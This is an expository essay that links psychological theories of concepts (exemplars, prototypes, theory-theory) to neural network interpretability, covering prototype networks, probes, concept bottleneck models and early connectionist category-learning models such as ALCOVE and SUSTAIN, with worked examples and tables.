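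Someone who reads the patch as an exemplar would expect the unit to respond to things that resemble it in every respect. If the patch is a summary, the user has to work out which respects matter, and a single picture doesn't contain that information. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give the example of a patch showing a white pelican's beak, where the unit might respond to the colour of the beak, its shape or the white neck. They changed the hue, shape, texture, contrast or saturation of photographs and recorded how far each change lowered the similarity. One unit, whose patch came from a spotted catbird, responded to the dotted texture and not to hue, although the bird is green and a person might expect the unit to detect that colour.

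To measure how broad units are, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues took the ten patches that matched each unit best and checked how often they contained the same annotated body part. The average on the training photographs was 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.13 for ProtoTree. PIP-Net scored 0.63 with the same type of underlying network and 0.92 with a newer one, so part of its advantage comes from the newer network. A unit can score low and still be consistent, for example if it responds to anything bright blue. Whether or not a low-scoring unit is consistent, a user who saw only one of its ten patches would probably name the wrong property.

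Misjudging how broad a unit is matters most when people use the explanation to correct the network. In Bontempelli and colleagues' method, a person marks units that have picked up something irrelevant, such as a blue square added to every photograph of one species, and further training discourages the network from using it. The person judges each unit from several training images that activate it strongly, including the one that supplied its vector. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets people sort a unit's patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else", so that the network can split the unit in two. Its 54 participants saw the units with the most dissimilar patches, so their answers don't show how common mixed units are.

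Even a correctly understood unit may not explain a decision. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with five units for two species of penguin. In one image, a royal penguin's beak produces the highest similarity, 8, and the network answers "royal penguin" by 115 points to 47. In a second image, the beak is still the strongest match at 8, but two emperor-penguin units now score 6 and 7, and the network answers "emperor penguin" by 137 to 115. An explanation that shows only the strongest match would be the same for both images. In an exemplar model, the most similar memory can also belong to the losing category, because the decision depends on the sum of the similarities.

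Showing several patches for each unit makes it easier to see what they share, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that the user still has to infer the shared property. *DisParQ* (2026) tested directly whether people can do this. It showed 120 people several images of one learned part, then a new image with four marked regions, and asked which region the network had matched to that part.

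## Concepts as parts of theories, and what a single vector leaves out

Someone who looks at several patches from one learned part has to work out which shared property matters. The patches alone aren't enough to determine this, because any two things share endlessly many properties. For example, a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 10,001 kilograms, and both can be dropped. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made this argument against similarity-based accounts of concepts in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). Similarity can explain how people sort things only if something else determines which properties to compare.

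Murphy and Medin argued that people's knowledge determines which things belong together in a concept. If a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, the others may conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, even though they don't associate jumping into pools with drunks. In another of their examples, "prime numbers or apples" seems an arbitrary collection until we learn that these are the things Wilma talks about, and that she is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm.

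Defenders of similarity have tried to do without such knowledge. Rosch suggested that people choose the categories whose members resemble each other most and differ most from everything else. Bloch-Mullins (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*, objects that this determines the categories only if there is a single best way to divide the world. Early numerical taxonomists tried to classify organisms by giving equal weight to every legitimate biological feature, but found indefinitely many ways to divide an organism into features. The generalized context model could reflect such knowledge in the attention weight it gives each dimension, but researchers usually fit those weights to people's answers.

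### Skunks, pizzas and viruses

Frank Keil told children stories in which an animal or an object gradually turned into something else. In one, a raccoon ended up black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk. In another, a tire became a shoe. Children readily accept that an artifact has become something else, but they are more reluctant to accept this of an animal.

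The resistance grows with age. According to *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, Daniel Weiskopf's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five-year-olds thought the raccoon had become a skunk, seven-year-olds were more doubtful, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure this was impossible. Keil also described an animal that looked and behaved like a horse but had the insides, parents and babies of a cow. Five-year-olds called it a horse, seven-year-olds leaned towards a cow, and adults were almost certain it was a cow.

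Keil took this as evidence that children acquire a causal theory of what makes an animal the kind it is. The age at which children make this shift varies with the task. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), which compares transformations of foods and non-foods, cites earlier studies in which four-year-olds already relied more on internal properties. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland have argued that a network that learns only associations can reproduce such shifts.

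Lance Rips found a similar split in adults in *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization* (1989). He described a round object about three inches across, between a US quarter and a pizza in size. On average, people judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They presumably knew that a mint fixes the size of its coins, while a cook can make a pizza of almost any size.

The result is fragile, however. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, they found the split only when people had to think aloud. Hampton found that similarity predicted most membership decisions well, with exceptions such as the whale. Rips's result shows that people can sort an object by what they know even when that conflicts with what they see, but it gives little evidence of how often they do.

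Woo-kyoung Ahn and Nancy Kim studied which features count for most. In one kind of experiment, people learned about an example with a cause that produced two effects. They then saw one new example that shared only the cause and another that shared only the two effects. The second shared more features, but most people grouped the original with the first. Ahn and Kim call this the causal status effect. A prototype model could reproduce the choice by giving the cause more weight than both effects combined, but it would need a reason for choosing that weight, which theory-theory provides in advance.

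Bob Rehder's experiments are harder to explain with a weighted sum of features. He invented a species, the Lake Victoria shrimp, and told people that a high level of the neurotransmitter ACh caused its long-lasting flight response. People rated a shrimp as a better member of the species if its features fitted this causal link. High ACh with a short flight response doesn't fit, and neither does low ACh with a long one, so the effect of a long response on the rating depends on the ACh level. No weighted sum of the two features can reproduce this dependence, as with the size and material of spoons.

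### Objections to theory-theory

Critics often complain that the word "theory" is too vague. Keil himself said that the most important problem for future research in the field was to say what distinguishes a theory from any other body of information. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff proposed strict conditions, under which a theory must be abstract, coherent and causal, must support predictions and explanations, and must change in response to evidence. But people have the concept of billiards without knowing the rules, and newspaper readers have the concept of a Higgs boson without knowing any particle physics. Susan Carey replied that educated adults who aren't scientists have only about a dozen theories, each covering a whole domain such as biology or economics, and that concepts are parts of these theories.

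Causal models give the idea a more exact form. A causal model of a car is a set of features joined by arrows: the wheels and engine make it drivable, being drivable lets it carry people, and the engine also makes it noisy. An arrow means that one feature brings about another and makes it more probable. But Bloch-Mullins argues that a causal model doesn't determine by itself whether a feature is present. Someone may believe that hormones make teenagers slam doors, but that belief doesn't determine how hard a door must shut to count as slammed. Experiments have mostly hidden this problem by describing features as simply present or absent. People still need to judge similarity to apply a theory to a particular case.

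Another objection is that if a concept's place in a theory makes it the concept it is, then two people with different theories of life don't share the concept of life, and nobody can disagree with their former self. A scientist who rejects an old theory would no longer have the concepts needed to state what she rejects. Gopnik and Meltzoff accept part of this and suggest that young children are somewhat incomprehensible to adults. Carey instead distinguishes what a concept refers to, which can stay the same, from its role in a person's thinking, which changes. In the terms used earlier for snakes, the child and the adult share a concept but have different conceptions.

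Infants and animals raise a third difficulty. Gopnik and Meltzoff credit infants with theories because babies search for an object that has disappeared behind a screen at nine months, but not at six. Critics answer that scientists revise theories under social norms about evidence, which infants haven't learned. If a theory can be as simple as the belief that hidden things still exist, it's hard to say what wouldn't count as one. But if a theory has to resemble science, the view implies that infants and dogs have no concepts, although dogs plainly sort things.

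### The argument against probe directions

Theory-theory suggests an argument against explaining a network by concept directions:

1. Its role in explanation and inference makes a concept the concept it is.
2. A probe's direction tells a researcher only whether, or how strongly, a property is present.
3. So finding the direction doesn't show that the network has the concept.

The conclusion is modest, since it allows that the network may have the concept anyway. It also doesn't need the strongest reading of the claim about roles, on which any difference in theory makes a different concept. That reading would mean that a network could never share a concept with a person. But it is too strong, because it would also mean that a five-year-old who thinks a dyed raccoon is a skunk doesn't share our concept of a raccoon.

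A weaker reading of "concept" is still possible. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) collects undemanding criteria from the philosophy of animal minds. One example is a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but a third dog always as a threat. It seems to represent the animals separately from their roles and to be able to recombine them. Another example is Alex, a parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained to say in what respect two objects were the same or different, even when he had never seen the objects before.

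Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels drew a minimum standard for having a concept from the abilities of Alex, a parrot. By their standard, an animal has the concept of red only if it also has the concept of a contrasting colour and concepts of at least two properties of another sort, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. The animal doesn't need a theory of colour. But a single direction in a network can't meet the standard, because it requires several representations that can be combined. So a researcher who has found only a "red" direction has not shown that the network has the concept of red, even by this minimum standard.

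### What gives a vector its meaning

A probe's score measures only the presence or strength of a property, but the vector itself may do more. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that nobody can determine a vector's meaning in isolation, because the meaning comes from the vector's relations to other vectors and from the computations that use it. Philosophers call this kind of meaning conceptual role.

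Their illustration comes from computing. A computer without built-in fractions can store *a*/*b* as the pair (*a*, *b*) and add two of them by the rule

(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*).

The pair (1, 2) could stand for either 1/2 or 2/1, and the computer's rule for adding pairs determines which. The rule turns (1, 2) and (1, 3) into (5, 6), which is correct if the pairs stand for 1/2, 1/3 and 5/6. If the first number were the denominator, the computer would have added 2 and 3 and got 6/5, which is wrong.

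One operation may not be enough to fix the meaning, though. To multiply, the computer uses (*ac*, *bd*), which turns the same two pairs into (1, 6). This is correct on both readings, since a half times a third is a sixth and two times three is six. Someone who only saw the computer multiply could not tell which number was the numerator. Similarly, a direction in a network that behaves like "striped" in one task may mean something else in another.

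A vector can also contain information that no probe for a property would find. Piantadosi and colleagues describe systems that store a fact by multiplying two vectors number by number. Here is a tiny invented version:

- Washington is (1, 1, −1, −1) and Virginia is (1, −1, 1, −1).
- Their product, (1, −1, −1, 1), stores the fact that Washington was born in Virginia.
- The inner product of this vector with the Virginia vector is 0, so a probe along the "Virginia" direction finds nothing.
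- Dividing the stored vector by Washington gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which is Virginia.

Such systems can also encode logical rules and graphs, including those that causal models use, so in principle vectors can represent a whole theory. But designers of these systems usually start with random vectors, which lack the similarities that put "robin" near "sparrow" in a language model. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task may use its own projection of a shared vector, and leave the details to future work.

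This view answers the objection that vectors can't be concepts, but it also supports the argument against probes. If the computations give a vector its meaning, then we have to study those computations as well as find the vector. The view is also very permissive. Vectors can hold definitions, prototypes, relations and theories, so we can't tell which of these a particular network has learned just from knowing that it uses vectors.

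### Lake and Murphy's list

Before this reply, Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, had asked what word representations must support to work as people's do. In their view, a word points to a concept, which gives access to a person's wider knowledge. They imagine Marjorie telling Todd that she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and that Fred is her dog. Todd understands at once that someone has to feed Fred and let him out, though she hasn't said so. They thought the models of the time predicted judgements of word similarity fairly well but fell short on five other abilities.

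| What people do with words | What has changed since 2021 |
|---|---|
| Describe a scene in front of them, or understand such a description | Models trained on both images and text now do this routinely |
| Choose words because of their own desires, goals and beliefs | Still in dispute |
| Follow instructions appropriately | Models now follow instructions, and some act through software |
| Produce and understand new combinations of concepts | Much better, though Piantadosi and colleagues still counted it as a weakness in 2024 |
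| Change their beliefs when someone tells them something | Models use new information within a conversation, but their weights stay the same afterwards |

On goals, Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think large models probably plan implicitly as they write, though more crudely than people do. They also dispute how much reference matters to meaning. People understand "postage stamp" without having considered glass stamps, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants might make from pheromones. The concept centers on someone paying for the thing and attaching it to a letter for delivery. Text contains many traces of such connections, so a model could learn them without seeing a stamp.

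The improvements since 2021 are in whole systems. A model that can infer from "Fred is my dog" that Marjorie has to go home uses many layers of processing to do so, and nobody has shown that the vector for "dog" would be enough without them. Lake and Murphy's criticism of word vectors therefore still has some force, even where their doubts about language models now look mistaken.

### Changing a direction and checking the inferences

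Changing a representation and seeing which conclusions the network then draws is a better test than using a probe. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains that accuracy alone isn't enough, because a network that sorts cats from dogs perfectly may conform equally well to the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". To identify which rule it uses, a researcher needs to find the internal structure that causes its answers. Budding applies the philosopher Martin Davies's term "tacit knowledge" to rules that a system doesn't state anywhere but whose structure drives its behaviour.

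Her main example is a 2022 edit by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. Afterwards, the model also wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, an inference nobody had edited. But Meng and colleagues changed the model's weights, not a concept direction, and one continuation doesn't show that such edits reliably affect related inferences.

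Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) ran a wider test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, collecting about 5,000 edits together with the facts that should change as a result. For instance, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also infer that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods they tested did not make these further changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, which suggests that the models could draw the inferences but that the edits weren't changing the right parts of the model.

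Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing concepts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used features similar to those of sparse autoencoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas, which the prompt didn't mention, on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the Texas features as an intermediate step in finding the capital.

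Their medical example is closer to what theory-theory is about, because an illness explains its symptoms. The researchers described to the model a woman thirty weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. They found features in the model for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that would explain all of these symptoms. When they suppressed those features, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness. This showed that its original suggestion depended on the pre-eclampsia features, which a probe score could not have established.

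These are selected cases, and the researchers report that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each test also covers only one or two inferences, and, as with the fractions, a representation could behave correctly in one computation and wrongly in another.

Keil's stories suggest a more demanding experiment. If researchers had one direction for "looks like a skunk" and another for "has skunk parents", they could raise each one while a model reads about an animal, then ask what the animal is and what its babies will look like. Under an adult's theory, raising the parentage direction should change both answers. Raising the appearance direction should change them if the story doesn't otherwise explain the stripe, but not if it mentions dye. If a network only associated stripes with skunks, raising the appearance direction would have the same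 effect in both stories. The dye story is needed because an unexplained stripe is good evidence that an animal is a skunk, so even a network with a good theory would respond to it.

Such experiments are likely to find what Boge calls functional concept proxies. He credits neural networks with these internal structures, which give them abilities like those that concepts give people, or even better ones, but fail in circumstances where a concept wouldn't. Interventions can measure how often and where the proxies fail.

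### Bottleneck models with relations between attributes

Researchers can build some inferences into a network instead of searching for them in a trained one. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the attributes affect the label but not each other. If someone corrects "has a cough" from no to yes, the score for "has a virus" does not change.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), by Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, adds correlations between the attributes, so that correcting one score also shifts related ones. This made corrections considerably more effective in their experiments on artificial data and photographs. But correlation has no direction, so correcting the cough changes the virus and vice versa, whereas in a causal model the virus would affect the cough but not the reverse.

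*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) links attributes with causal arrows. The network computes each attribute from its causes, so setting an attribute by hand changes its effects but not its causes. Dominici and colleagues report that these models predicted about as accurately as networks without a causal structure, and that correcting an intermediate attribute improved the predictions that depended on it. People can also ask what the model would have predicted if an attribute had been different. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) derives the causal graph from data combined with background knowledge such as scientific texts. These models also kept their accuracy and responded better to corrections than standard bottleneck models did.

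The right behaviour depends on what the person is doing. A doctor who notices a cough that the network missed has gained evidence of a virus, so the score for the virus should rise. A doctor who wonders what would happen if the patient inhaled pepper and coughed shouldn't expect a virus to result. Correlations are enough for the first case, but the second depends on the direction of causation, from virus to cough. People with a theory of illness handle both, and so can a causal model that treats observing a value differently from setting it.

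Other concepts are relations between things. "Parent" applies to a pair of people, and no list of one person's attributes can express it. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), by Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues, presents models that let attributes apply to pairs or larger groups and predict a relation from other relations. Such a model could infer from Ann being a parent of one of Carl's parents that she is his grandparent. In tests ranging from classifying images to filling gaps in databases of facts, the models performed as well as less transparent relational networks and responded well to corrections.

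In all these models an attribute has a real role, because other attributes and the label depend on it. That role is limited by the graph, which typically links a few dozen attributes at most. The encoder also still learns each attribute from labelled examples. As with the bird attributes, a unit named "has skunk parents" may respond to something that goes with having skunk parents, such as a stripe. Anything that depends on that unit would then receive the wrong information, even if the graph were correct.

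## Earlier neural network models of how people learn categories

A unit in a concept bottleneck model means "has a cough" because somebody assigned it that meaning, even if it learns something slightly different. In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists began training networks whose middle units, known as the hidden layer, had no assigned meaning, and proposed some of them as theories of how people learn concepts. They then had to work out what the hidden units represented. Interpretability researchers now have the same problem with much larger networks.

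### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Each fact has the form (person, relationship, person), such as (Colin, has-mother, Victoria). The network receives the first two terms and is trained to output the third.

Every person has a separate input unit, so Colin's input is no more similar to his sister Charlotte's than to any of the Italians'. But the information about all 24 people has to pass through a layer of only six units. Hinton trained the network by back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the correct one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) describe the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

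Hinton then examined the weights from the 24 people to each of the six units. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another varied with generation, and another with the branch of the family. The network learned these properties from who was related to whom, since its input did not include them. Most of the other units did not vary with nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern of activity as the Italian in the corresponding place in the other family tree, and learning about one family helped with the other. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network correctly completed all four remaining facts in one run and three in another, though four facts is a very small test.

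Hinton wanted to avoid arguing about whether such a network understands what "old" means. He proposed describing a unit by the set of people who activate it, so that each unit divides the people into two groups. A division is useful if it helps express a regularity, such as that the husband of an old person is usually old too. Researchers do much the same when they label a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. But the set of people who activate a unit doesn't determine which property it stands for, because different properties can apply to the same people. In these trees, the oldest generation consists of exactly the people who have grandchildren, so the same unit could stand for "old" or "is a grandparent".

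### Learning from errors without a hidden layer

In 1988, Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower proposed a network without a hidden layer. Each feature has an input unit with a weight for each category. For each category, the network adds the weights of the features present. If the total is *o* and the correct answer is *t*, every active weight changes by λ(*t* − *o*), where λ is a small learning rate. Because all the active weights receive the same correction, what the network learns about one feature depends on the features that accompany it.

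An invented set of eight patients shows the effect.

| Symptoms | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Nosebleed only | 1 | 1 |
| Nosebleed and cramps | 1 | 1 |
| Cramps only | 0 | 4 |

Among patients with a nosebleed, half have the rare disease and half have the common one, whether or not they also have cramps. If the rare disease is coded as 1 and the common one as −1, the weights settle near 0.4 for a nosebleed and −0.8 for cramps. The network therefore favours the rare disease for a patient with only a nosebleed, although the two diseases are equally common among such patients. This happens because the four patients with only cramps make the weight for cramps strongly negative, and the weight for a nosebleed rises to offset this in patients who have both symptoms.

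Kruschke recounts in *ALCOVE* that when a feature occurred equally often with a rare and a common category, people who saw only that feature mistakenly chose the rare category significantly more than half the time. A simple exemplar model that kept count of the examples didn't reproduce this mistake.

A single layer of weights can't learn that spoons are either small and metal or large and wooden. Gluck and Bower solved this by adding an input unit for every combination of features, such as "small and metal". This takes 26 units for three features with two values each, and 59,048 units for ten such features.

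### Six ways to divide eight shapes

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the standard test for models of category learning in 1961. People learn to sort eight items, which vary in three two-valued features, into two categories of four. There are only six ways to do this if we count ways that differ only by swapping features or values as the same.

The original study measured only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, repeated it with 120 students, 40 for each type of problem. The items were squares or triangles, filled with solid or dotted lines, and large or small. In the table below, the three digits stand for shape, lines and size, and the errors are averages over 25 blocks of 16 trials.

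| Type | Members of category A | People's errors | Exemplar model, equal attention | Exemplar model, best attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1.0% | 83% correct | 99% correct |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 3.2% | 72% | 85% |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | 6.1% | 78% | 78% |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 6.5% | 79% | 79% |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | 7.5% | 73% | 75% |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 14.3% | 65% | 65% |

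The last two columns come from applying the generalized context model to a memory of all eight items. With equal attention, each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. "Best attention" divides the same total attention among the features in whatever way gives the most correct answers.

Type I depends on shape alone. Type II depends on a combination of shape and lines, and size is irrelevant. Types III to V mostly follow one feature but have exceptions, and Type VI requires all three features. People learned Type II faster than Types III, IV and V, which didn't differ significantly from each other. A model based on similarity, with equal attention to each feature, predicts that Type II should be harder than Types III to V. It predicts the observed order only if people learn to ignore size.

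Gluck and Bower's network with combinations also learns Type III before Type II, the reverse of the human order, because three pairs of feature values, such as "square with solid lines", occur only in category A in Type III, but only two do in Type II. The human order is also relevant to linear probes, because a flat boundary can separate the categories of Type IV but not those of Type II, which people found easier.

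### ALCOVE

John Kruschke's ALCOVE, published in full in 1992, learns how to distribute attention. Its hidden layer is an exemplar model, with one unit for each training item.

1. The input units hold the new item's value *x*ᵢ on each dimension *i*, and each dimension has an attention strength αᵢ.
2. The hidden unit for a stored item **h**ⱼ has the activation *a*ⱼ = exp(−*c* Σᵢ αᵢ|*h*ⱼᵢ − *x*ᵢ|), which is the similarity formula of the generalized context model.
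3. The output for category *k* is *o*ₖ = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ*a*ⱼ. The association weights *w*ₖⱼ can be negative.
4. The probability of choosing category *k* is exp(φ*o*ₖ) divided by the sum of the same expression for every category. A higher φ makes the choice more consistent.
5. After feedback, the error for each category is *e*ₖ = *t*ₖ − *o*ₖ. Each association weight changes by λ*e*ₖ*a*ⱼ, which is Gluck and Bower's rule applied to stored items instead of features.
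6. Each attention strength changes by −μ Σⱼ(Σₖ *e*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ)*a*ⱼ*c*|*h*ⱼᵢ − *x*ᵢ|, where μ is a second learning rate.

The last rule lowers attention to a dimension if stored items that differ on it support the right answer, and raises it if they support the wrong one. Suppose squares belong to A and triangles to B, and size is irrelevant. All four shapes have hidden units, both attention strengths start at 1, all association weights start at 0, and the correct answers are 1 for the right category and −1 for the other. With *c* = 1, λ = 0.1 and μ = 1, learning begins like this:

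| Item shown | Category | Attention to shape afterwards | Attention to size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small triangle | B | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Large square | A | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Training on the small square gives every stored item some association with A, so the network favours A for the small triangle. Among the stored items that differ from the triangle, the small square supports this wrong answer most strongly. It differs from the triangle only in shape, so attention to shape rises the most. The small square then supports the right answer for the large square despite the difference in size, and attention to size falls.

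Nosofsky and colleagues fitted ALCOVE's four adjustable settings to the learning curves for all six types together. The model accounted for 95.5% of the variance, compared with an average of about 86% for three rival models with four or five settings each. Because they tested every model on the same curves they had fitted it to, the comparison is more informative than the 95.5%.

ALCOVE can stretch its space along a dimension but not along a diagonal. Similarly, people usually take longer to learn categories separated by a diagonal boundary. The direction of the axes therefore affects how both learn, but it doesn't affect Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept regions.

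Kruschke says ALCOVE is meant to model the course of learning, not to discover new representations. He decided beforehand what its hidden units stand for, so researchers don't have to work that out. But they must already know which dimensions people use, which they typically derive from judgements of similarity.

### SUSTAIN

In *SUSTAIN*, Love, Medin and Gureckis (2002; final version 2004) present a network that adds hidden units as it learns. Each hidden unit is a cluster, and the network starts with one, centred on the first item. The cluster most similar to a new item determines the prediction. If the prediction is right, the cluster moves a little towards the item, so it ends up near the average of its members. If the prediction is wrong, the network adds a new cluster centred on the item. For example, a bat resembles a cluster of small birds, so the network predicts "bird". When it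 receives the correct answer, "mammal", it adds a cluster for the bat.

A cluster with many members works like a prototype, and a cluster with one member works like a stored exemplar. On the six types, SUSTAIN usually ended with two clusters for Type I, four for Type II, six for Types III to V and eight for Type VI. It therefore learned Type I with one prototype per category and memorised every item in Type VI. The number of clusters in SUSTAIN depends on the errors the network makes, whereas Singh and colleagues chose the number of centres in the mixture models they trained on photographs.

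The result also depends on the order of the items. If all four spoons came before any other utensil, SUSTAIN would make no mistakes and keep a single cluster, which would drift towards the middle of the plane. People's learning also depends on order, although not necessarily in the same way.

An earlier experiment with nine photographs of faces favours SUSTAIN over purely exemplar models. People needed an average of 7.1 rounds to learn a different first name for each face, but 9.7 rounds to learn which of two last names each face had. ALCOVE, an exemplar model, stores the same nine faces in both tasks and could not reproduce the advantage for first names. SUSTAIN did, using nine clusters for first names and usually seven for last names. However, Love and colleagues first had to add a dimension representing whatever was unique to each face, and they fitted its importance to the data. Without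 it, SUSTAIN learned the last names more easily than the first names. The addition is plausible because real faces have individual peculiarities, and ALCOVE was given the same dimension.

SUSTAIN also forms different clusters from the same items when the task changes. People who learn by predicting a missing feature focus on what is typical of each category, while people who learn by sorting items focus on what distinguishes the categories. This difference may be a reason not to expect a network trained only to classify birds to represent what a typical crow is like.

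### Broad distinctions before fine ones

David Rumelhart's semantic network, which Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied in *Semantic Cognition* (2004), learns facts about things instead of category labels. One group of input units stands for items, such as "canary" and "oak", and another for relations, such as "can" and "has". The output units stand for properties, so "canary" with "can" should activate "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". As in Hinton's family trees network, the item units first feed into a small layer of their own.

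At several points in training, Rogers and McClelland grouped the items by how similar their patterns in this layer were. At first the patterns were nearly alike. Then plants separated from animals, later birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items from each other. Rogers and McClelland compared this with children, who also tend to grasp broad distinctions first. They also added random noise to the trained patterns to imitate semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of word meanings and objects. Like patients with the disease, the network lost knowledge of specific properties, such as singing, before general ones, such as moving.

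Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explain the order of learning in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They analysed a network whose hidden units only add up their weighted inputs, so they could solve the equations for learning exactly.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Sings | Swims | Has acorns | Has thorns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
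| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition breaks this table into independent patterns. The singular value of each pattern measures how much of the table it accounts for.

- **What all four items share:** "grows" contributes 4 to the squared value, "moves" and "has roots" contribute 2 together, and the individual properties contribute 1. The singular value is √7, or about 2.65.
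- **Animals against plants:** "grows" contributes nothing, so the singular value is √(2 + 1), or about 1.73.
- **Canary against salmon, and oak against rose:** only the individual properties matter, and both singular values are 1.

Let *a* be how strongly the network has learned a pattern with singular value *s*. In suitable units of time, *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*). The rate includes the factor *a* because the signal passes through two sets of weights, and while both are small, each slows the growth of the other. Learning is therefore slow at first, then fast, and it levels off as *a* approaches *s*. If *a* starts at 0.01, the pattern is half learned at time ln(*s*/0.01 − 1) / (2*s*). This time is 1.05 for what all the items share, 1.49 for the difference between animals and plants, and 2.30 for the individual differences.

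In a network without a hidden layer, such as Gluck and Bower's, the rate would be *s* − *a*. Every pattern would then be half learned at the same time, about 0.69, so the stages would disappear.

The network's predictions for the canary change as it learns each pattern.

| Patterns learned so far | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Sings | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
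| Also animals against plants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All patterns | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The predictions in the first row are the average of all four items, and those in the second are the average of the animals. The network treats the canary first as a prototypical living thing, then as a prototypical animal, before it learns the facts about canaries. The prediction that canaries swim gets stronger before it disappears. Saxe and colleagues connect temporary errors like this with the mistakes of young children, who may say that worms have bones.

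The exact solution depends on simplifications, including equally frequent items and units that only add up their weighted inputs. A network of such units couldn't learn the spoons from their size and material, so the theory doesn't cover every kind of category.

### Can a network replace a theory?

Theory-theorists argue that people's causal knowledge determines which properties matter to a concept. Rogers and McClelland claim that a network can learn this from the way properties go together, which they call coherent covariation. If the table of four items also includes "has eyes" for the two animals and "has leaves" for the two plants, the singular value for the pattern that separates animals from plants rises from 1.73 to 2.24, and that pattern is half learned at 1.21 instead of 1.49. The network learns sooner that canaries move because the new properties divide the items in the same way.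 A property that doesn't fit in with the others isn't learned sooner in this way.

This could explain why people give some properties more weight, and why children's judgements about raccoons and skunks change without any new theory of biology. It only partly answers Murphy and Medin's objection to similarity-based accounts, because researchers chose the properties in the network's training data and left out ones such as "weighs less than 10,000 kilograms". The network only had to learn how much weight to give the chosen properties, while people also have to find them.

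Causation is harder to model, because a network can learn that wings and flight go together without representing that wings make flight possible. With enough examples, a network with nonlinear hidden units could learn to rate Rehder's shrimp as people do, since it could respond to combinations of features. But Rehder's participants didn't need many examples, because he told them about the causal link.

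Networks trained in this way also tend to learn slowly, and teaching them new facts in isolation can destroy old ones. McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that people avoid this loss with two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex learns gradually from a mix of new and older ones. This is a reasonable defence of the network as a model of long-term knowledge, but it means the network alone doesn't fully explain how people learn concepts.

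### What carried over to modern interpretability

Piantadosi and colleagues treat the semantic network as an early example of the approach behind the word vectors of current language models. Researchers still use several of the early methods of analysis. Shani and colleagues clustered language models' vectors and compared the clusters with human categories, much as Rogers and McClelland grouped their items. Probing goes further than Hinton's inspection of weights, because researchers can test a probe on new inputs. Researchers can also damage a network's patterns more precisely to see which abilities fail. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, suppressed only the features for pre-eclampsia.

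*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) draws on the mathematical work of Saxe and colleagues. It attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models to patterns of word co-occurrence.

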